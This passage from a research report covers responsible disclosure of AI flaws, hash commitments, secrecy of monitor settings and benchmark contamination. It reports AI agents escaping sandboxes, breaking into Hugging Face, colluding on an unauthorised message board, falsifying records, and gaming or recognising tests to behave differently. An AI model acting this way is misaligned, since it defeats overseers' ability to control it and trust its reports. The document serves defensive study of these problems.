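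An academic paper typically reports one or a few flaws, so it is unlikely to swamp maintainers. Its authors should normally set a publication date when they report the flaw and allow one short extension if the vendor can show progress. Conference deadlines make this harder. If authors report a flaw the week before they submit, the paper may be due online before the vendor has had a fair chance to act.

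### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can correct the faulty lines and check that the attack no longer works. A language model has no such lines, but its developer can train it further or put filters around it. The attack may then succeed less often, or it may fail while a reworded version still works.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent then obeys, has no complete fix yet. OpenAI calls it an open challenge and expects to be working on it for years, so authors can't reasonably wait for a complete fix before publishing. They can discuss the general weakness, which is already public, while treating an attack on a particular product as a vulnerability to report. Before the deadline, they should agree with the developer on what will count as fixed. For example, they might require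 that the reported text no longer works, or that it and a hundred variations succeed less than 1% of the time.

One weakness may also affect many companies' models, because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. The authors then have to tell several competitors, and each new recipient adds a risk of leaks. Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix, partly because wider sharing has led to leaks and slower patches. No single vendor is responsible for a flaw common to many models. Liu and colleagues faced this problem in their study of AI search and reported privately to all ten services.

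An agreement to keep a flaw secret can also fail without a leak, because someone else may find the flaw independently. The Decoder describes a flaw in Linux, which many organisations distribute in their own versions. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had agreed with these distributors to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Authors who notify several AI developers should therefore set one disclosure date for all of them and have a short public warning ready in case the news gets out early.

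When a model has open weights, which anyone can download, the developer can release a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies that people already have. Delaying publication gives honest users time to switch to the new version or add a filter. But someone who wants harmful answers will keep the old copy, and the attack will always work on it. Once honest users have had time to react, waiting longer achieves little, and the reviewer must return to the question of marginal uplift.

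It can also be unclear whom to tell about a flaw. If the flaw lies in the interface through which other companies use a model, it affects the developer and every company that has built a product on that model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had worked on attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data and on stealing part of a production language model. At an October 2024 workshop that Freedom to Tinker summarised, he said he wanted clearer norms. As a security tester he had set procedures to follow, but his procedure for AI flaws amounted to writing a paper and putting it online.

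Developers have begun to provide channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for instance, gives one address for reporting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and another for ordinary security bugs. The company also argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers need a way to tell one another about serious risks and their remedies.

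At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a fuller scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. It adapts the security procedure to AI by adding more detailed model documentation, automated checks of reported flaws and an adjudication process. Its scope expands as people find new uses for a system. Adjudication could matter a great deal because a researcher and a developer may disagree about whether a biased or harmful answer is a flaw, whereas people seldom disagree about whether a crash is one. Many speakers also called for legal protection for outside researchers, who may otherwise hesitate to report flaws.

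Some security specialists thought that people exaggerate the differences between AI and software vulnerabilities. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, considered searching for the two very similar, according to Freedom to Tinker. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads an AI security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure programming practices. That is one expert's impression, but it suggests that a reviewer should first find out whether the flaw is in the model or in the ordinary software around it. If it is in the software, the usual procedure will probably work.

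### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case that involved both kinds of flaw. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf.

CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked them. The team later found a way past those protections by combining the software flaws with a weakness in the AI agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

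| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | CAISI finds the vulnerabilities and reports them at once |
| Within one business day of the report | OpenAI fixes them |
| 12 September 2025 | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 25 September 2025 | CAISI publishes a short notice |

The paper was published about six to ten weeks after the fix. OpenAI could make the repair on its own servers, so the reported attack should no longer have worked by September. A 90-day deadline would have allowed far more time than this repair needed.

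OpenAI published the number of flaws, their general type, the approximate success rate and the possible harm. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI didn't publish the location of the flaws, the text used against the agent or any code. CAISI's notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), contains no technical detail and directs readers to the companies' posts.

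This was enough for users to see how serious the flaws had been and for other developers to learn that two manageable problems can combine into a serious one. But researchers outside the two organisations can't check the success rate or whether the repair was complete, and the only detailed account comes from the company whose product failed. Because the flaws were fixed so quickly, OpenAI or CAISI could probably have published more about the ordinary software flaws. Caution about the AI part of the attack makes more sense, since similar attacks may work on other companies' agents.

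If CAISI's team had stopped at its first impression, it could have honestly described the two flaws as harmless and published them in full. When authors say that nobody can exploit a flaw, a reviewer should therefore ask who tried to exploit it and whether they had expertise in both AI and conventional security.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

Withholding details makes a claim hard to check. Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave access to about 50 organisations instead of the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) said this was in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but expressed reservations about what the public was given.

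*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found so far. The team therefore described several findings only in general terms, without naming the software, and conceded that this made some claims hard to verify. As partial proof, they published a cryptographic hash of each withheld document that the post mentioned.

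A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Researchers can use this to commit themselves to a finding:

1. Write the finding in a file, *m*, and compute its hash, *h* = *H*(*m*).
2. Publish *h* and keep *m* secret.
3. After the vendor has fixed the flaw, publish *m*.
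4. Any reader can now compute *H*(*m*) and check that it equals *h*.

This works because a good hash function makes it impractical to work back from *h* to *m*, so the hash doesn't reveal the flaw. It also makes it impractical for the researcher to prepare two different files with the same hash and choose later which to reveal. Anthropic's April post used a version of the SHA-3 standard that produces 224-bit hashes. The best general method of finding two different files with the same hash would need about 2¹¹² attempts, which is far beyond any existing computer.

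A hash doesn't keep a file secret if the file's contents are easy to guess. If a researcher hashes a file containing only the name of the affected product, an outsider could hash the names of a thousand popular products and look for a match. A long report with technical details is much harder to guess. For a short report, the researcher can add a long random string before hashing and reveal the string with the file.

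Carlini and colleagues point out that a hash shows only that they had certain files at that time, and that the files could be empty. Until the team reveals the files, readers have no evidence that the flaws are real or serious. Afterwards, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the text, and they can test its claims.

Anthropic later put its findings into a public ledger, which its *About this dashboard* explains. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry contains only a hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the status, severity and date of discovery, and it reveals the project and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. It marks the findings it withdraws but never removes a hash, so it can't commit to many guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones.

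Anthropic says on the dashboard that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. This makes the date a weak point, and firm proof of it would have to come from a copy of the page that someone else saved.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. The share is low partly because some reports were recent, and the 3,225 findings that no outside firm checked before they went to maintainers may include false alarms. Even so, the situation is very different from the one in which Project Zero argued that enforcing a disclosure deadline does little harm, when only a handful of flaws missed the deadline.

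Hashes don't make anyone keep a deadline either. In June 2026, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being revealed and that the ledger had hardly changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could check his complaint against the ledger. In November, Anthropic was giving maintainers 30 more days on serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. That was considerate to the maintainers, but it shows the deadline was less firm than it looked.

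Researchers can use the same method for an ordinary AI paper with almost no effort. If they withhold an appendix of attack prompts, they can print its hash in the paper and later prove that they had the prompts when it was published. They must keep the exact file, since one extra space would change the hash. A hash doesn't replace review, so at least one independent reviewer should read the withheld appendix before publication.

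### Describing a defence that is still in use

The details of a flaw lose most of their value to attackers once the vendor has fixed it, but the details of a defence stay useful to them while the defence is deployed. A reviewer should therefore distinguish the design of a defence from its configuration.

Authors can usually publish the general design of a defence, for example that a second model reads conversations and sends suspicious ones to a member of staff. The configuration is riskier to publish because someone could use it to evade the monitor. It includes the score that triggers a referral to staff, the list of watched phrases, the languages the monitor handles badly and the kinds of file it doesn't read.

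Many security researchers would object to hiding anything. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Secrets leak, and outside experts can't find mistakes in a design they haven't seen. A company can also hide a poor defence by claiming that disclosure would be dangerous. Openness has worked for hash functions. Anyone can read the SHA-3 standard, but knowing it doesn't help them reverse a hash.

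But Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, and a monitor's configuration is in some ways like a key, though a much worse one. A good cryptographic key is long, random and easy to replace. An alarm threshold may be one number between 0 and 1, and changing it means either missing more misuse or flagging more innocent users. The monitor's blind spots are even harder to change, because the developer may have to retrain it. Detection rules therefore lose value once they are known, and a developer that expects them to stay secret for ever is making the mistake Kerckhoffs warned about.

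OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI systems for the British government, provides some evidence that such secrets matter. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for ways round OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI told it how the safeguards were designed, let it read the monitoring models' written reasoning and gave it versions of its own models without certain protections. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says this access made the testing more efficient and exposed failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to discover.

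This supports some secrecy, but it can't show how much each piece of information helped, because the testers had all these advantages together and no second team worked without them. OpenAI also has an interest in saying that real attackers would struggle. The testers used insights into the system's design as well as its settings, so publishing a very detailed account of a design can be risky too. The example most strongly supports sharing such details with trusted testers rather than publishing them, since they helped a trusted tester find weaknesses that OpenAI then repaired.

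OpenAI's public account of this work is a reasonable model for authors. OpenAI disclosed that by the end, developing a universal attack (one that works across many harmful requests) took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This tells the public how the defence works and may discourage attackers, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many warnings lead to a ban. It also disclosed that some settings had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation, but only after improving them and without saying which they were. Authors who find a gap in a defence should treat it like any other unfixed vulnerability by reporting it and waiting before they publish.

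Keeping a detector's settings secret protects it more when attackers can't easily find them by trial and error. A system that bans users after repeated failed attempts limits how often attackers can guess the threshold. But attackers who can download the detector can test it as often as they like without being banned, so leaving the threshold out of a paper hardly slows them down.

Secrecy also harms science, because readers can't judge a detector without numbers. Authors can often report how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises across a range of thresholds, without saying which threshold the company uses. They should usually report the overall miss rate as well. An evader who learns that a monitor misses one attempt in five still doesn't know how to get past it, and customers and regulators need the figure to decide whether to trust the system.

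This caution isn't needed for a detector that exists only in a laboratory. Its authors should publish everything, including its thresholds, because nobody depends on it yet and other researchers may find its faults before anyone does. A company that later deploys it can choose new settings and keep them secret. When the company replaces those settings, it can publish the old ones, provided the new system doesn't share their blind spots.

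## How can a publication spoil a held-out evaluation?

Publishing tasks from a held-out test can spoil the test even if nobody intends harm. If crawlers collect the tasks as training text, the next model that learns from them may score too high. No software patch can fix this, so the test's makers have to write new tasks, which can take experts months if the test is difficult.

### Why a test must be unseen

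When people test a model on 500 problems, they usually want to know how it would do on all problems of that kind, including those nobody has written yet. The 500 problems are a sample, like the people who answer an opinion poll.

Blum and Hardt (2015) set out the statistics in *The Ladder*, a study of machine-learning competitions. Suppose a test has *n* tasks, chosen at random from a much larger population. A model's true accuracy is the share of that population it would solve, and its score is the share of the *n* tasks it does solve. If the developer chose the model without any knowledge of the sample, the probability that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). For 500 tasks and a difference of six percentage points, this limit is about 5%.

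That guarantee fails if the training data included the tasks, or if the developer adjusted the model after seeing how it scored. The score alone doesn't reveal this, because a model could reach 49% through ability or partly through memory. Training on the subject is still allowed, just as a student who has studied algebra for years can sit a fair algebra exam if she hasn't seen the questions.

### What leaked tasks do to a score

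Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *p* the share of tasks that have leaked. Suppose the model solves every leaked task and solves the rest at rate *a*. Its measured score is then *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*. With *a* = 0.40 and *p* = 0.15, the score is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.15 = 0.49.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% leaked | Score with 15% leaked | Score with 30% leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
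| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.915 | 0.93 |

The inflation is *p*(1 − *a*), because a leak only helps on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed. Weak models' scores therefore rise most, and a leak that reaches every model narrows the gaps between them. In the table, a 15% leak shrinks the gap between the 0.40 model and the 0.60 model from 20 points to 17. A leak that reaches only one model can also reverse a ranking. If only the 0.40 model had the leak, it would overtake a rival whose true accuracy is 0.45.

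The formula assumes that the model solves every leaked task and that leaked tasks are of average difficulty, which is rarely exactly true. A model may remember leaked tasks only vaguely, and if it solves 70% of them, the score in the example falls from 0.49 to 0.445. Leaked tasks may also be easier or harder than average. If the model would have solved all of them without the leak, its score stays at 0.40, and if it would have failed them all, its score rises to 0.55. Anyone who knew *p* could calculate the true accuracy from the score, but outsiders almost never know *p*.

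### Tasks and answers in training data

A developer may unknowingly train a model on tasks from a paper's appendix or on an answer file from a public repository. The two main ways to detect this are to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores drop, and to prompt the model to find out what it has memorized.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) took the first approach. It compared models' accuracy on GSM8k, a widely used public set of school mathematics problems, with their accuracy on GSM1k, a new set the researchers created for the comparison. A model that had learned to solve such problems should do about equally well on both. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did worse on them at almost every size and version.

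If the new test had been harder by accident, the best models' scores should have dropped too, but they showed little or no drop. The researchers found that the more likely a model was to generate GSM8k's problems, the more its accuracy tended to fall on the new ones. They concluded that contamination (a model's exposure to test material) was one cause of the drops. Even the models with the largest drops still showed real mathematical ability.

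OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) took the second approach. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects, each paired with a human programmer's fix. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each problem's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model graded how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

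For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of one problem and its fix when GPT-5 gave it only the task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen test material, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, so *p* in the formula is unknown. It says that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but not by how much. The closest available measure is the 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the setting and the software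 version that introduced it. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of its score on the 500 problems, but OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one.

Those problems were almost impossible because their tests were faulty. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes that didn't use a particular function name. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and further gains so close to the limit are likely to come from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, now labels the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

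Publication review could have prevented only part of this. The fixes were public before anyone turned them into a test, and models had probably learned many of them from the projects' code. The reply Gemini gave from an identification number suggests that the benchmark's own files had also entered the training data, but this is weak evidence because the number also points to the original change in the project's records. A reviewer should ask where a test's tasks came from before spending much effort on hiding them.

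OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken. A less contaminated test can still be inaccurate, so developers who replace a leaked test in a hurry may introduce a new source of error.

### Answers found during the test

An AI agent with internet access can look up answers it didn't learn in training. Developers can't prevent this by filtering the training data, and it can happen even if they finished training the model before anyone wrote the test. If authors post an answer key for other researchers' convenience, it can spoil results the day they post it.

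The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports a case that Frontier Security disclosed. The company was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from other systems. A configuration error had left outgoing connections open. The model found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution.

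Frontier had built the sandbox with software from UK AISI, and the two disagree about the cause. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier calls the open connection a leak in the sandbox, while UK AISI holds the software's users responsible. Either way, the shortcut existed only because the answers were on a public site. The press reports cover a single test by a company that sells security, so nobody can infer from them how often models do this. Frontier expects it to be common, and Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports the company's conclusion that a sufficiently capable agent will find any available path to the internet.

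Frontier recommends blocking network access by default and examining what the model did as well as its final answer. Both measures are sensible, but a much larger incident a month earlier showed that neither is fully reliable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its models, with reduced safeguards, on a published cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a given software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden string, or flag, as proof of success. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately. But they exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many public AI models and datasets.

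Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe how the incident developed:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
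| --- | --- |
| 8 | Agents set up a shared message board without permission |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 11 | The attack begins, and about 700 agents eventually take part |
| 12 | Many of the agents' runs end, for reasons METR doesn't know |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off access |

Over that period about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

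OpenAI and METR differ on what the agents were looking for. In a preliminary account on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database and were intent on solving the benchmark. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they had no legitimate solution to steal. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

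The agents hesitated to submit those flags because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR thinks they believed this because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. OpenAI's version had no such check, and METR understands that the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

METR's explanation is more convincing, because its investigators could follow the agents' written reasoning and OpenAI had labelled its own findings preliminary. The two accounts are partly compatible, since agents looking for clues about a scorer could still have copied solutions they came across. METR's account has limits too, because its investigators left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

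The ExploitGym paper described its scoring method, as a good paper should, and agents under test planned around that description. The paper's strict scoring rule, which OpenAI wasn't using, seems to have discouraged the agents from cheating in a simple way and led them to attempt something far more damaging. We can't tell from one incident what they would have done without the paper, but an account of how a test awards marks can clearly affect the behaviour of the systems that take it.

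The incident also shows why examining an agent's record may not be enough. The agents developed ways to falsify their records, and METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records. The falsifications it noticed were small trials, but it couldn't rule out having missed larger ones.

### Tuning to a published description

Developers can also raise a test score without seeing any of the test's tasks. Suppose a paper reveals that a secret medical test consists of short cases with four possible answers, and prints two examples. A developer could write 20,000 practice questions in the same form and train a model on them. Some of the improvement would come from medical knowledge, which the test should measure. The rest would come from habits that help only with questions of this form, such as ruling out the two options that resemble each other least.

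One way to separate the two is to ask the same questions in another form. If the model's score rises from 40% to 52% on the four-option version but only from 40% to 43% when it has to write its own answer, most of the gain comes from the format. The leak formula doesn't measure this effect, because no task has leaked and *p* is zero.

The evidence for such tuning is indirect. The GSM1k researchers identified contamination as only one cause of the drops they found, so practice on similar problems could be another. The pattern within model families fits both explanations, since a developer is likely to reuse its data and training methods from one version to the next. In SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI audited had tests that required particular details in the code. A model tuned to such tests could pass some that a good programmer would fail.

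Developers can use a published description of a test to train models on similar tasks. This is hard to prevent, because readers need at least a rough description to interpret the scores. Withholding the tasks themselves protects a test from memorisation, but much less from this kind of practice.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 60% of test conversations as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would then measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.10 × (1 − 0.60), or 4%. On a test of dangerous skills, a model might instead perform worse on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is.

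Several studies provide evidence that models can recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes' results on existing deception tests suggested that models may recognise many of the prompts as tests. The paper also notes that asking a model whether it is being tested may itself give it the idea, which makes this recognition harder to study.

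By 2026 the problem had begun to affect evaluations of leading models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned (inclined to act against its developer's intentions) because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. Later that year, in *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) released a tool that measures how well models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

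When a model recognises a test, it is much less certain that publication is the cause. The model might have learned the tasks or read a description of the scenario, or it might notice that test questions are often tidier and more artificial than what real users write. Withholding a paper's details would help in the first two cases but not the third. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to the format of the questions. The researchers warn that different benchmarks may measure different aspects of awareness, so a result on one may not apply to another.

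These studies show that models can tell many tests from ordinary use, but they don't isolate the effect of a published description. A fairly simple way to measure it directly would be to train one copy of a model on a paper that describes a test and another copy on an unrelated paper of the same length, then compare how often each recognises unpublished tasks from that test. Without such a result, a reviewer can reasonably treat the risk as plausible and remove distinctive details that readers don't need, such as an invented company name that appears in every scenario. There is less reason to hide the general idea of a test whose artificial style may give it away anyway.

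Li and colleagues faced a similar choice and released their dataset, which includes transcripts from current evaluations and from ordinary use. Testers can use it to see which of their tests are too obviously tests, but a model trained on it could learn to tell evaluations from ordinary use.

### What repeated scores give away

Each reported score on a held-out test reveals some information about the answers, even if the tasks and answers themselves stay secret. One score reveals very little, but anyone who can submit many sets of answers, using earlier scores to choose each new set, can infer more about the hidden answers. Statisticians call the resulting error adaptive overfitting.

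Blum and Hardt showed that on an ordinary leaderboard with a test of *n* yes-or-no questions, *k* adaptive submissions can inflate a score by on the order of √(*k*/*n*). Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the possible inflation, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

Consider a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject:

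1. The contestant submits 100 sets of random answers. Chance alone moves each score away from 50%, typically by about 1.6 points.
2. In every set that scored below 50%, the contestant reverses all the answers. All 100 sets now score 50% or more, with an average of about 51.3%.
3. For each question, the contestant takes the majority answer across the 100 sets and submits the result.

Each set contains only a little information, but the majority vote combines it. Here √(*k*/*n*) is √(100/1,000), or about 0.32. This method inflates the score by roughly a third of that, so the final submission scores about 60%. On new questions the contestant would still score 50%. The best of the 100 random sets would have scored about 54% on its own, so most of the gain comes from combining them.

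Publishing results question by question is far worse. On a yes-or-no test, a table that marks each answer right or wrong reveals all 1,000 correct answers, because every wrong answer identifies the right one. A reviewer who is content with an overall score in the main text should still check whether the supplementary files contain such a table.

The risk is smaller for many tests of language models. If the task is to write a working program, learning that one attempt failed doesn't reveal a successful one. But a developer that tests 20 versions of a model and reports the best score will still overstate that version's accuracy, even if all 20 are equally good. On 1,000 questions with a true accuracy of 50%, the overstatement would average about three percentage points if the versions' errors were independent, and less if they tended to fail on the same questions.

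Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A contestant who submits random answers then learns almost nothing from the small fluctuations around 50%. With *k* submissions and *n* test questions, the maximum error is of order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly as submissions increase. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later added randomness to make the error shrink faster as the test grows, at a rate of 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3). *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends the simpler safeguard of judging contestants only on questions for which the organisers have never reported any accuracy.

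These results describe what a determined contestant could do. Blum and Hardt examined the submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, and found little overfitting. The leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

The Kaggle result supports a reasonable objection to all this caution. Contamination often changes scores only slightly. The best models in the GSM1k study did about as well on fresh problems as on old ones, and the largest drop was 8%. Withholding tests also prevents outsiders from checking the questions, finding faulty ones or repeating the results. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were available to read.

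Whether an effect is small depends on what people use the score for. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. For a model with a true accuracy of 75%, a 15% leak adds almost four points, which is more than half of that gain. An error of that size hardly matters to someone asking whether models can write software at all, but it matters a great deal to someone comparing this year's models with last year's.

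The GSM1k results also come from 2024 and concern what models had learned in training, so they don't show that the risk from agents looking up answers during a test is small. If an agent can reach a complete answer key and uses it every time, *p* is 1 and the score is 100%, whatever the agent's ability.

The direction of the error matters as well as its size. If contamination inflates a score on a test of dangerous skills, the developer may take unnecessary precautions, but if a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test, the developer may release an unsafe system. Reviewers should therefore be stricter about tests of safe behaviour than about general tests of programming or mathematics, where small errors in the score seldom lead to harm.

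When a paper would expose only one task, the effect on the test is often small enough to justify publication. The invented screenshot in the list of five checks accidentally shows one task and its solution. If the test has 500 tasks and the model's true accuracy is 40%, the leak raises the measured accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the authors could drop that task from future runs. If the test consists of ten long tasks for an agent, the same leak adds six points, and dropping the task removes a tenth of the test.

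## How can evaluation results be published without giving away the test?

Readers need enough information to trust a score, but the tasks behind it become less useful once they are public. Governments have only recently begun advising evaluators on this. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), appeared in July 2026 and is for outside organisations that run automated tests of language models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote a companion piece on publication, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is Canada's industry department).

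### What official guidance lets evaluators withhold

The Network wants evaluators to report each result with its statistical uncertainty, the reasoning effort they set, and any sign that the model noticed it was being tested. They should also record the model version, the company that served it and whether its safeguards were on, and keep complete logs, though they need not publish them. The Network gives only one sentence of advice on secrecy, which is that evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping questions, answers or both private. Australia's Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to use existing tests but not how to build new ones. This is partly why the advice on secrecy is thin.

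The Network also advises evaluators to read the test items themselves where possible. An evaluator who borrows someone else's private test may not be able to read its items, so the two pieces of advice can conflict.

The Canadian institute says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It says they may withhold dangerous content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test sets that could end up in training data. When they withhold a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they made and validated it, and they can invent similar examples to show what it looks like. They can give more detail to trusted bodies such as governments than to the public, and the developer may need all the findings to fix its model.

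UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian piece as a case for maximum transparency. But the Canadian institute argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk of contamination, because a developer can use the released tasks to generate many more like them. The institute does not specify how large that proportion should be.

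### Public, semi-private and private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that people can solve without special training. ARC Prize keeps three sets of tasks for different purposes:

| Set | Who sees the tasks | Use | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Everyone | Research and practice | Models have probably trained on it |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and, during a test, the company that runs the model | Official leaderboard | The company keeps a copy |
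| Private | A few trusted parties | Final results of a contest | Theft or a careless insider |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers. Each company must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. In the contest, entrants submit programs that run on Kaggle's machines, so the tasks don't have to be sent to the entrants. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as free from leakage in theory.

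In July 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme in which it tests models submitted by developers on hidden datasets provided by outside groups, then publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). It launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. This is safer than sending tasks to a developer, but it only covers models that developers volunteer.

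ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Companies can train on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap between the two scores may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when a model gets better at everything, and it disappears once a model solves nearly every task in both sets.

Scores on public and held-out tests can also differ by chance. Before verifying an outside entry on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize wants the entry's public and semi-private scores to be within three percentage points of each other. The semi-private set has 120 tasks. If the public set is the same size, both are random draws from one pool, and a system solves half the pool, its two scores will differ by more than three points over half the time, even without a leak. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which reduces this noise but can't remove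 it.

### When a tested developer can see the tasks

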